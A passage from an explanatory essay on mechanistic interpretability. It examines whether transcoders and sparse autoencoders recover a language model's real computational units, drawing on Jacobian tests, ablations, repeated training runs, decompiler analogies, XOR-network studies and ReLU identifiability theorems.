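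Korznikov and colleagues then trained two replacements for the middle layer's MLP, a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder, each with 8,192 features and eight active at a time. The autoencoder has the same design as the transcoder, but it reconstructs the MLP's output from that output and never receives the MLP's input. For each real neuron, they found the feature with the most similar output weights, then averaged the cosine similarities. The average was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder, compared with about 0.24 expected for random directions. The transcoder also had the lower reconstruction error, at 0.01 against 0.038, and it stayed ahead when the researchers changed the number of active features or the rule for choosing them.

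Here the transcoder matched the output more closely than the autoencoder and also had more accurate units. But the two also take different inputs, so the closer match may not be why the transcoder's units were more accurate. Korznikov and colleagues credit the transcoder's task. A transcoder has to reproduce the MLP's response to its inputs, whereas an autoencoder can divide up the output in any convenient way.

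The same result shows how much the mechanism can differ when the output error is small. The transcoder could have copied the MLP's weights and made no error. Training instead led to an error of 1% and an average similarity of 0.709, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. The average may combine near-perfect matches with neurons that the transcoder missed entirely. Any missed neurons are likely to be ones that rarely activate, because these hardly affect the error, even though they count as much as common ones in the average.

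Ordinary networks with fewer neurons can match a layer's output while dividing the computation among their neurons differently. Korznikov and colleagues trained an MLP with 1,024 neurons, and no limit on how many could be active, to imitate the sparse layer. Its error was 0.078, but a typical neuron mixed the roles of about 150 of the original ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran a similar test on one 10,240-neuron MLP from Gemma 3 4B. They trained student networks of the same design and counted how many of the original neurons had a counterpart with similar input and output weights.

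| Neurons in the student | Original neurons with a counterpart | Maximum, if each student neuron matches one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,240 | 72.6% | 100% |
| 5,120 | 28.2% | 50% |
| 2,560 | 6.3% | 25% |
| 1,280 | 0.9% | 12.5% |

The unexplained variance rose from 2.3% for the largest student to 15.2% for the smallest. The smallest student reproduced about 85% of the variance with almost none of the original's neurons. One original neuron was active on opening brackets, and the student had no neuron like it. But the student had a neuron for dashes that was active in many of the same places and pushed the output in the same direction.

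### Transcoder features that are neurons

A large language model's own neurons can serve as a partial answer key. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the features of 13 open transcoders with the neurons of the MLPs they replace, in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. These MLPs are gated, which means that each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, *g* and *u*. It passes *g* through a smooth function *σ* and multiplies the results:

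*a* = *σ*(*g*) · *u*

When a neuron is strongly active, *g* is usually positive, so *a* has the same sign as *u*. The value *a* is strongly positive mainly when the input resembles the sum of the two lists of weights, *W*<sub>up</sub> + *W*<sub>gate</sub>, and strongly negative mainly when it resembles the difference, *W*<sub>gate</sub> − *W*<sub>up</sub>. The researchers therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its input and output weights both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron.

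Neuron features are a minority of the features in a transcoder but account for a large share of its activations in later layers. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, they made up 8.9% of one transcoder's features and 63.8% of its activations. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the figures were 37.1% and 82.8%. Explanations of late layers therefore rely heavily on units that exist in the network itself, though researchers could have read those units from the network without training a transcoder.

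To test the other features, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared Jacobians, which show how a layer's output responds to small changes in its input. A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum with one term for each active feature, so they could compute it separately for neuron features and for the rest. They measured Jacobian alignment, the cosine similarity between two Jacobians treated as long lists of numbers. In Gemma 3 4B, alignment with the original MLP was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, almost the same for the neuron features alone, and about 0.05 for the other features alone. Keeping an equal number of the MLP's most active neurons, which requires no training, gave alignments 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders' in late layers.

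An alignment of 0.3 means that the transcoder poorly predicts how the layer responds to a small push in an arbitrary direction, not that 70% of the mechanism is wrong. Superposition may fill the original's Jacobian with weak side effects, which Olah argues a good transcoder should leave out. A transcoder that reproduced one part of the Jacobian exactly and omitted an unrelated remainder would score 0.3 if the reproduced part held 9% of the sum of the squared entries, since 0.3² is 0.09. A transcoder that captures everything important could therefore score low if the rest is mostly side effects. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't measure how large the side effects are.

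They do rule out another harmless explanation, that a few dozen active features are too few to reproduce a large table. They calculated the best possible score with that number of features, and the most active neurons came fairly close to it. But this comparison favours the neurons, because they have the network's own weights and reproduce its side effects too.

The low total for the other features doesn't show that all of them are meaningless either. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons were active in one layer, but none was specific to red. One also responded to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to words that sound like "red". A transcoder had two features that responded only to "red". Combinations of four neurons approximated these features' output weights fairly well, with cosine similarities of 0.85 and 0.78. Features like these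 could be real units that the network spreads over several neurons.

### Removing features from the network

Jacobians cover only small changes, so Shabalin and Piotrowski also removed features' contributions entirely. Earlier researchers had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B largely to 28 neurons in one layer. Setting those neurons to zero reduced the model's accuracy on sums from 94.3% to 23.6%. A transcoder for that layer had 87 features that wrote to the same part of the residual stream, and 63 of these features closely resembled the neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski subtracted the contributions of all 87 features from the MLP's output, accuracy fell to 30.6%.

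Removing only the 24 weaker features had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski think these features are artefacts of incomplete training. However, removing only the other 63 left accuracy at 75.2%, far above 30.6%, so the weaker features seem to carry information that matters once the others are gone.

Even a successful intervention should be compared with an alternative. In *DifFRACT*, researchers tried to make an image generator draw objects in unusual colours, such as a white stop sign, by suppressing a feature for red and three other features. When they chose the three from an attribution graph, 82.1% of the images had the requested colour, compared with 76.7% when they chose features that were often active at the same time as the red one. The difference wasn't statistically significant. Suppressing the graph's features destroyed the object less often, in 13.8% of images compared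 with 21.7%. Most of the success in changing the colour would have been possible without knowing how the features were connected.

### Training the same transcoder twice

If a transcoder finds units that the network really has, a second one trained from different random starting weights should find them too. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of top-*k* transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B and counted the features whose input and output weights both had a close match in the other transcoder.

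| Features in each transcoder | Features that recur | Neuron features among them |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

Neuron features made up most of the recurring features in every pair except the largest, where they made up just under half. Making the transcoder about 30 times larger only roughly doubled the number of recurring features. The largest transcoders had about as many recurring features as the layer has neurons, counting each sign separately.

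Many of the others had hardly moved from their random starting weights. At the end of training, their input weights had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with the starting ones, compared with about zero for neuron features. When the researchers instead started each feature from a neuron's input weights, training reached the same loss faster, and 92% of the features ended up with input weights similar to a neuron's, up from 11%. Those weights had mostly survived from the start, so this doesn't show that training discovered the neurons. But it does show that two transcoders can have the same loss and largely different features, so comparing their losses can't establish which set is right.

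Transcoders with JumpReLU behaved differently. In one pair with 262,000 features each, about 67,000 recurred and only 13,000 were neuron features. So at least 54,000 recurring features matched no single neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain them. Their Jacobian results also come from JumpReLU transcoders, though mostly from ones that Google trained. Features may therefore recur reliably and still do little to reproduce the layer's response to small changes. They might recur because both transcoders were trained on the same text with the same loss.

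*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* shows how the training target affects whether similar features recur across training runs on a four-layer language model. The researchers paired each feature with its closest counterpart in a second run and averaged the cosine similarities. Per-layer transcoders scored 0.81 when trained to reproduce each layer's output and 0.44 when trained to match only the network's final output. For cross-layer transcoders, the scores were 0.61 and 0.35. If recurrence is a sign of real units, training directly for an output match made the units less trustworthy. The researchers give recurrence limited weight because a network may have many equally good decompositions.

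### When two output measures disagree

Which replacement matches the output more closely can also depend on the measure. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison, neurons with a learned correction had lower KL divergence than transcoders but higher reconstruction error. Adding terms to the correction, such as a direct connection from the layer's input, lowered the reconstruction error but not the KL divergence. Other models showed the same pattern.

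Both results are possible because reconstruction error counts every direction in a layer's output equally, whereas KL divergence depends only on what affects the network's final answer. Suppose a layer outputs (10, 1) and later layers use only the second number. A replacement that outputs (10, 0) has a squared error of 1, and one that outputs (7, 1) has a squared error of 9. Only the second leaves the network's answer unchanged, despite its larger error.

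The neurons also had the higher Jacobian alignment, so in this comparison the stand-in with the lower KL divergence was closer to the mechanism. But a lower KL divergence doesn't always mean a closer mechanism. In another experiment, Shabalin and Piotrowski started the features from neurons and added a term to the loss that pulled each feature's weights towards a combination of four neurons. The result had a slightly higher reconstruction error and a higher KL divergence than an ordinary transcoder, but its Jacobian was closer to the original's.

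### Replacing only some of the layers

A full replacement can give the right output even when its layers are wrong, because their errors can cancel. Suppose a network doubles a number in its first layer and adds 3 in its second, while a replacement computes 2*x* + 1 in the first layer and adds 2 in the second. With both layers replaced, the result is always 2*x* + 3, the same as the network's. With only the first replaced, it is 2*x* + 4, and with only the second, it is 2*x* + 2. Replacing one layer at a time shows that neither replacement layer computes what the original does, which no test of the full replacement's output could show.

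*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports an effect like this in transcoders trained to match the final output. During training, some transcoders received the original network's inputs at each layer, and others received the replacement model's inputs, including its errors. The researchers then tested both kinds with each type of input, replacing all four MLPs. The table shows how much the replacement increased the model's prediction loss.

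| Per-layer transcoders trained on | Tested on the original's inputs | Tested on the replacement's own inputs |
|---|---|---|
| the original's inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| the replacement's own inputs | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |

Each kind worked well only under the conditions it was trained in. The researchers conclude that the second kind had learned to imitate the MLPs and also to compensate for errors in earlier layers.

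They also trained transcoders one layer at a time. These increased the loss by only 0.13 to 0.19 when replacing a single MLP, but by 0.56 to 0.99 when replacing all four. A full-replacement test would therefore rank these transcoders below the ones that compensate, although they imitate their own layers better. The paper promotes a rival method, whose loss increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 under all conditions, so its researchers had a reason to look for this weakness. But the differences are large, and the best transcoders still beat the rival method under the conditions they were trained for.

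*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* shows that matching the network's internal states as well as its outputs may not prevent the problem. An adapter has much less to learn than an ordinary transcoder, because it represents only the difference between two models. Its training includes a bridging loss. At each step, the researchers pick a layer at random, run the reasoning model up to that layer, and pass its internal state to the replacement, which finishes the computation. They also do the reverse, and in both cases they penalise any difference from the reasoning model's output.

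Without this term, models that mixed original and replaced layers did much worse despite the close match in internal states, especially when the researchers replaced only the final layers. The later adapters then receive states from the reasoning model instead of from earlier adapters, and they had probably come to depend on small peculiarities in the earlier adapters' states. A measure of the average difference between states can miss such peculiarities, for the same reason that reconstruction error can miss a small value that determines the answer.

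With the bridging loss, every partial replacement the researchers tried had a lower KL divergence than the full replacement. Some of these tests switch between the models only once, which is what the loss trained the adapters to do. Replacing a single layer in the middle requires two switches, so it is a more independent test. With 28 layers, there are about 268 million combinations of original and replaced layers, too many to test.

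Replacing only some of the layers also can't reveal a skipped step if every layer's output is correct. With the cross-layer transcoder for the XOR network, any mixture of original and replaced layers gives the correct answer on all 16 inputs.

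## Whether a network has an original structure to recover

Some interpretability researchers describe their whole field as reverse engineering, and the comparison between decompilers and replacement models builds on that older comparison. Olah's informal 2022 note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, likens a trained network to a compiled program. In this analogy, the weights are the binary, the architecture is the processor that runs it, the activations are the program's memory, and a neuron or feature is a variable.

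Olah uses the analogy to answer the practical objection that a network has far too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it by trying them out. The same is true of a large program, yet reverse engineers often understand one, because its code is a finite description of what it does on all inputs. A network's weights are a finite description too. To read a binary, an engineer has to work out which parts of memory belong together as one variable and what each variable means. Transcoders are an attempt at the equivalent task for networks, finding units that people can understand separately, which Olah thinks is arguably the central task.

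Neural networks have no counterpart to source code, as Olah says in a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Software engineers start with a goal, write source code, and compile it, whereas training turns a goal directly into weights, and "there was never anything like source code in the middle". Interpretability researchers are therefore trying to produce something like source code for a program that nobody wrote.

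Basque and colleagues measure how far decompiled code is from its source. Interpretability researchers usually can't make the same comparison for a replacement model, because they know a network's intended structure only in small constructed cases, such as Lange and colleagues' XOR network.

A trained network still has an original in another sense, because its weights specify exactly which sums and nonlinear functions it computes, and in what order. Mechanistic faithfulness concerns those steps, so we can ask whether a transcoder has recovered them even without source code.

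Agreeing on what counts as one step is harder for a network than for `schedule_job`, whose function calls are natural units. A network's smallest steps are single multiplications, which a transcoder isn't designed to copy. Researchers want larger units. In the talk, Olah describes a feature as something like a fundamental unit of the network's computation, but admits to having no proper definition of a feature.

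### Leaving the source and leaving the steps

Most of the dispute over gotos is about source structure. Goto-free code departs from the source but still largely follows the binary's steps. For example, DREAM's version of `schedule_job` and the version that copies code both correctly show whether the program calls `refresh_jobs` before `fast_unlock`.

A transcoder can use different steps from the network's. The cross-layer transcoder for the XOR network computes the final value directly from the inputs, while the network computes it from two intermediate results. A reader who relied on the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the final value doesn't depend on those results. This is a more serious failure than a decompiler's awkward arrangement of if statements, because the reader wanted to learn the network's steps. The closest equivalent in a decompiler would be replacing a loop that adds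 the numbers from 1 to *n* with the formula for the sum, and none of the structuring methods in the dispute does anything like that.

SAILR is also a poor model for interpretability, because it gets closer to the source by departing from what the machine executes. In `schedule_job`, it puts back a test that the processor skips. That helps an analyst who wants to know what the programmer meant. But for someone who wants to know whether a language model really carries out the intermediate calculations in a maths problem, including a step that the network never takes would be an error, however natural the step looked. Phoenix, which prints the binary's graph more or less unchanged, is closer to what interpretability researchers want, even though its output is further from the source.

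Superposition complicates this contrast. In the talk, Olah suggests that a network in superposition behaves like a larger, sparser network folded onto fewer neurons. A toy model, for example, can represent five features in two dimensions when those features rarely occur together. If large networks work this way, a good transcoder unfolds them, much as SAILR undoes an optimisation, and its features can be right even if none of them matches a single neuron.

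GCC started from the program that SAILR is designed to restore, but nobody trained the larger network and then folded it. In a toy model, researchers choose the features, so they know what the unfolded version should contain. For large models, Olah described the evidence in 2023 as suggestive. The unfolded network is a hypothesis about the best way to describe the weights, and researchers have no earlier version to compare it with.

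### Compiler passes and training

SAILR works because Basque and colleagues know what GCC does to a program. They could trace gotos to particular passes because GCC saves its intermediate results and its developers documented the passes well in comments. Each pass also leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, so the code before and after it are two versions of the same program.

Researchers can also save copies of a network during training, but these copies don't serve the same purpose. A training step changes what the network computes, and usually has to in order to improve its answers. An earlier copy is therefore a different, less capable program rather than a cleaner version of the final one. Retraining with part of the procedure switched off doesn't help either, because it produces another network with its own behaviour.

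Researchers know some of what training tends to produce. Olah reports that every vision model the team examined contained neurons that detect curves. The team understood one model's curve detectors well enough to rewrite them from scratch. In language models, training produces induction heads, which are attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. They form at a point in training when the model's error drops noticeably.

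This knowledge is more like familiarity with common programming idioms than knowledge of a compiler. Researchers can use it to decide what to look for, as a language model uses knowledge of programmers' habits to guess the likely source of a binary. But it doesn't give them a list of changes to undo one by one. A transcoder's training loss doesn't provide that list either, because it includes only a general penalty for having many active features.

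### Equality on every input and closeness on a sample

Decompilers and transcoders also have different standards of success. A decompiler should produce code that behaves like the binary on every input, so any difference is a bug, even if the tests miss it. Researchers train a transcoder to reduce its average error on a sample of text, and they expect some error to remain. No clear line separates acceptable error from a sign that the transcoder works differently from the part of the network it replaces.

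In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) apply a standard closer to the decompiler's to neural networks. They study circuits, the parts of a network that researchers believe produce a certain behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by fixing the activations of everything outside it and checking on some sample inputs whether the circuit still gives the network's answer.

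Hadad and colleagues instead join the circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input. A verifier, which is a program that can prove statements about a network's outputs, then checks whether any input in a region makes the two outputs differ by more than a set tolerance. In tests on image classifiers, circuits selected by sampling could stop matching the network after tiny changes to the input. The new method finds circuits that provably match throughout the region.

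Such a proof would catch many errors that sampling misses, but it covers only outputs. The four-unit lookup table for the XOR network would pass an exact check of all inputs between −1 and 1, even though it leaves out the intermediate step.

### Many explanations of one small network

The argument so far has assumed that a network has one mechanism and that the difficulty is finding it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one explanation meets the usual criteria for a good explanation. They trained a network to compute XOR from two inputs. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to list every possible circuit.

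In one approach, they looked for circuits and then interpreted them. They removed different combinations of neurons and connections, ran what was left by itself, and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they looked for ways to label its neurons with logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted the neurons' activations. The circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

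A neuron that adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, can be labeled as either an OR gate or an AND gate. Its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if 1 and 2 both count as "true", and AND if only 2 does. Either label is acceptable as long as the researcher can label the later neurons to match.

In the other approach, Méloux and colleagues started with two candidate algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. They tested each mapping by changing an intermediate value in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the neurons, and comparing the outputs. They found 159 mappings with a perfect score, even after discarding any that a broader mapping already covered. Some supported one algorithm and some the other.

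This result weakens the case for using interventions to determine which mechanism a network uses. An intervention can refute an explanation, but in this test several incompatible explanations were consistent with the results of every intervention.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on networks with two to five neurons per hidden layer, trained on various logic gates. As layer size increased, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. The interpretation counts are lower bounds, because the researchers skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network's components.

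By contrast, training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations. With three neurons per hidden layer, the number fell as the researchers added logic gates, up to four. Beyond that, the change wasn't statistically significant. They had expected a network trained on more tasks to use its neurons more efficiently, leaving less room for alternatives. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the number of circuits but increased the total number of interpretations, and it had no significant effect on the number of mappings.

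They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, so the problem isn't limited to networks that compute a single logic gate. They couldn't list the circuits in the earlier layers because those layers were too large.

### What the count does and doesn't measure

These experiments concern circuits and interpretations, not transcoders. A circuit consists of the network's own neurons and connections, whereas a transcoder adds new units, so the 85 circuits don't show how many different transcoders would fit the same network.

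Nor do the 85 circuits show that the network has 85 mechanisms. An example from Hadad and colleagues makes this clear. Six components each compute something from two inputs, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, and the network combines all six with XOR:

| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| *v*<sub>1</sub> | *x*<sub>2</sub> |
| *v*<sub>2</sub> and *v*<sub>3</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub> each |
| *v*<sub>4</sub> and *v*<sub>5</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub> XOR *x*<sub>2</sub> each |
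| *v*<sub>6</sub> | always 0 |

Equal values cancel under XOR, so the result is always *x*<sub>2</sub>. The component *v*<sub>1</sub> gives this result alone, and *v*<sub>2</sub> and *v*<sub>4</sub> give it together, because *x*<sub>1</sub> XOR (*x*<sub>1</sub> XOR *x*<sub>2</sub>) is *x*<sub>2</sub>. Both circuits pass the test perfectly, but the network runs all six components every time. The test finds sets of components that could produce the result without the others, and a network with spare capacity can have many such sets.

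Some of the other cases where several descriptions fit come from the labels researchers give to activations. The neuron that fits both AND and OR has one exact description, that it adds its inputs. It becomes ambiguous only when a researcher has to sort its three activations into "true" and "false".

Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, taken from work on causal abstraction, under which an explanation would have to account for all of the network's internal states and give a causal reason for leaving any component out. That would rule out both small circuits in the six-component example, at least as accounts of the whole network. It is not known whether the standard would leave only one explanation in general. Preferring the smallest explanation isn't enough, since that didn't narrow the candidates to one in their experiments.

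They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Olah distinguishes between faithfulness and simplicity. One mechanism may have several correct descriptions, for example when many separate features approximate a smooth range of values. A clumsy description makes the network harder to understand, but it isn't false. So having several explanations is a problem when they describe different steps, as two different algorithms for XOR do, but not when they describe the same steps in different terms.

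The XOR results suggest two opposing effects for transcoders. A transcoder has to reproduce a layer's whole output on varied text, which is a much greater demand than computing one logic gate, and greater demands reduced the number of explanations in these experiments. But a transcoder's features can take almost any form, whereas circuits are limited to the network's own neurons, and this freedom could allow more explanations. It seems to matter in practice, since most features in Shabalin and Piotrowski's top-*k* transcoders didn't recur in a second training run.

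### When a function determines the weights

Some theorems about plain ReLU networks suggest that the original structure is unique. They address whether a network's weights can be worked out from its output for every possible input. Reordering or rescaling neurons never changes the function, so the weights can be recovered at best up to those two changes.

*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that for every ReLU architecture with at least two units in the input and each hidden layer, there is an open set of weights that the network's function determines up to reordering and rescaling. Because the set is open, weights in it stay in it after any small enough change, so they aren't isolated cases. Earlier theorems covered only networks whose layers never get wider, or whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input.

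The proof builds on a method by Rolnick and Kording, which reads the weights from the places where the function's slope changes. Consider this small network with inputs *x* and *y*:

*f*(*x*, *y*) = ReLU(2 ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(*y*) − 1)

The first-layer neurons switch on at the straight lines *x* = 0 and *y* = 0. The second-layer neuron switches on at the line 2 ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(*y*) = 1, which has two bends. To the left of *x* = 0, it is the horizontal line *y* = 1. It then slopes down from (0, 1) to (½, 0), and below *y* = 0 it runs vertically.

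The line bends exactly where it meets the first-layer lines, which shows that this neuron comes after the other two and receives input from both. The middle part falls by 2 for every unit to the right, which gives the ratio between the two weights. The line would be the same if the first neuron computed ReLU(2*x*) and had an output weight of 1, because this is only a rescaling.

Other results do not require knowing the function everywhere. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives conditions under which two networks with the same number of neurons in each layer must have equivalent weights if they agree on a given domain. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) also considers when a finite number of inputs is enough.

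A favourable reading of these theorems supports the hope that a network's behaviour can reveal its mechanism. If two networks of the same shape compute exactly the same function, and the weights of one are in the set the theorems cover, then both networks work the same way, neuron by neuron.

### Why the theorems don't cover transcoders

Not all weights belong to that set. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, describe several ways in which weights can change without affecting the function. If a neuron is never active, small changes to its input weights make no difference. If two neurons in neighbouring layers are never active at the same time, the weight between them has no effect. Their experiments on networks with random starting weights suggest that such freedom becomes almost certain as networks get deeper, but rare as the hidden layers and the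 input get wider together. They didn't test whether trained networks follow the same pattern.

Removing unnecessary neurons doesn't always solve this problem. Grillo and Montúfar show that some networks can't lose any neuron without changing their function, but their weights can still vary without changing it, in ways other than reordering and rescaling.

The theorems also compare networks of the same architecture, and a transcoder has a different one. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, show how much that matters with two tiny networks:

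ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − *x*)) = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1)

Both sides return 0 for negative *x*, *x* itself between 0 and 1, and 1 for anything larger. The network on the left has two hidden layers and the one on the right has one, but comparing their outputs can't tell them apart on any input. Zhang and Bölcskei also give a complete set of rules for turning any suitable ReLU network into any other that computes the same function for inputs between 0 and 1. The rules come from a logic in which statements can be partly true. They can add or remove layers, so they describe a family of mechanisms behind each function.

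Another result by Grillo and Montúfar limits this freedom. For most architectures, there is an open set of weights whose function no shallower network can compute exactly, however wide, unless the shallower network's weights happen to satisfy some exact relation. A shallower stand-in would therefore usually differ from the original on some inputs, but these may be inputs that nobody tests, as with the XOR lookup table.

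The theorems also require exactly equal outputs, which transcoders never achieve on real language models. They don't establish how far the weights can differ when the outputs nearly agree. Shabalin and Piotrowski's student networks suggest that the weights may differ quite a lot. Even the largest student, which closely matched the original layer's output, had no counterpart for more than a quarter of that layer's neurons. The original layer was gated, so the theorems for plain ReLU networks wouldn't have applied even if the outputs had matched exactly.

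Researchers who build transcoders already have the network's weights. They lack a readable account of what the weights do, and theorems about recovering weights don't provide one. Similarly, when two source programs compile to the same binary, a decompiler has every instruction, but the instructions don't determine how the programmer arranged the if statements.
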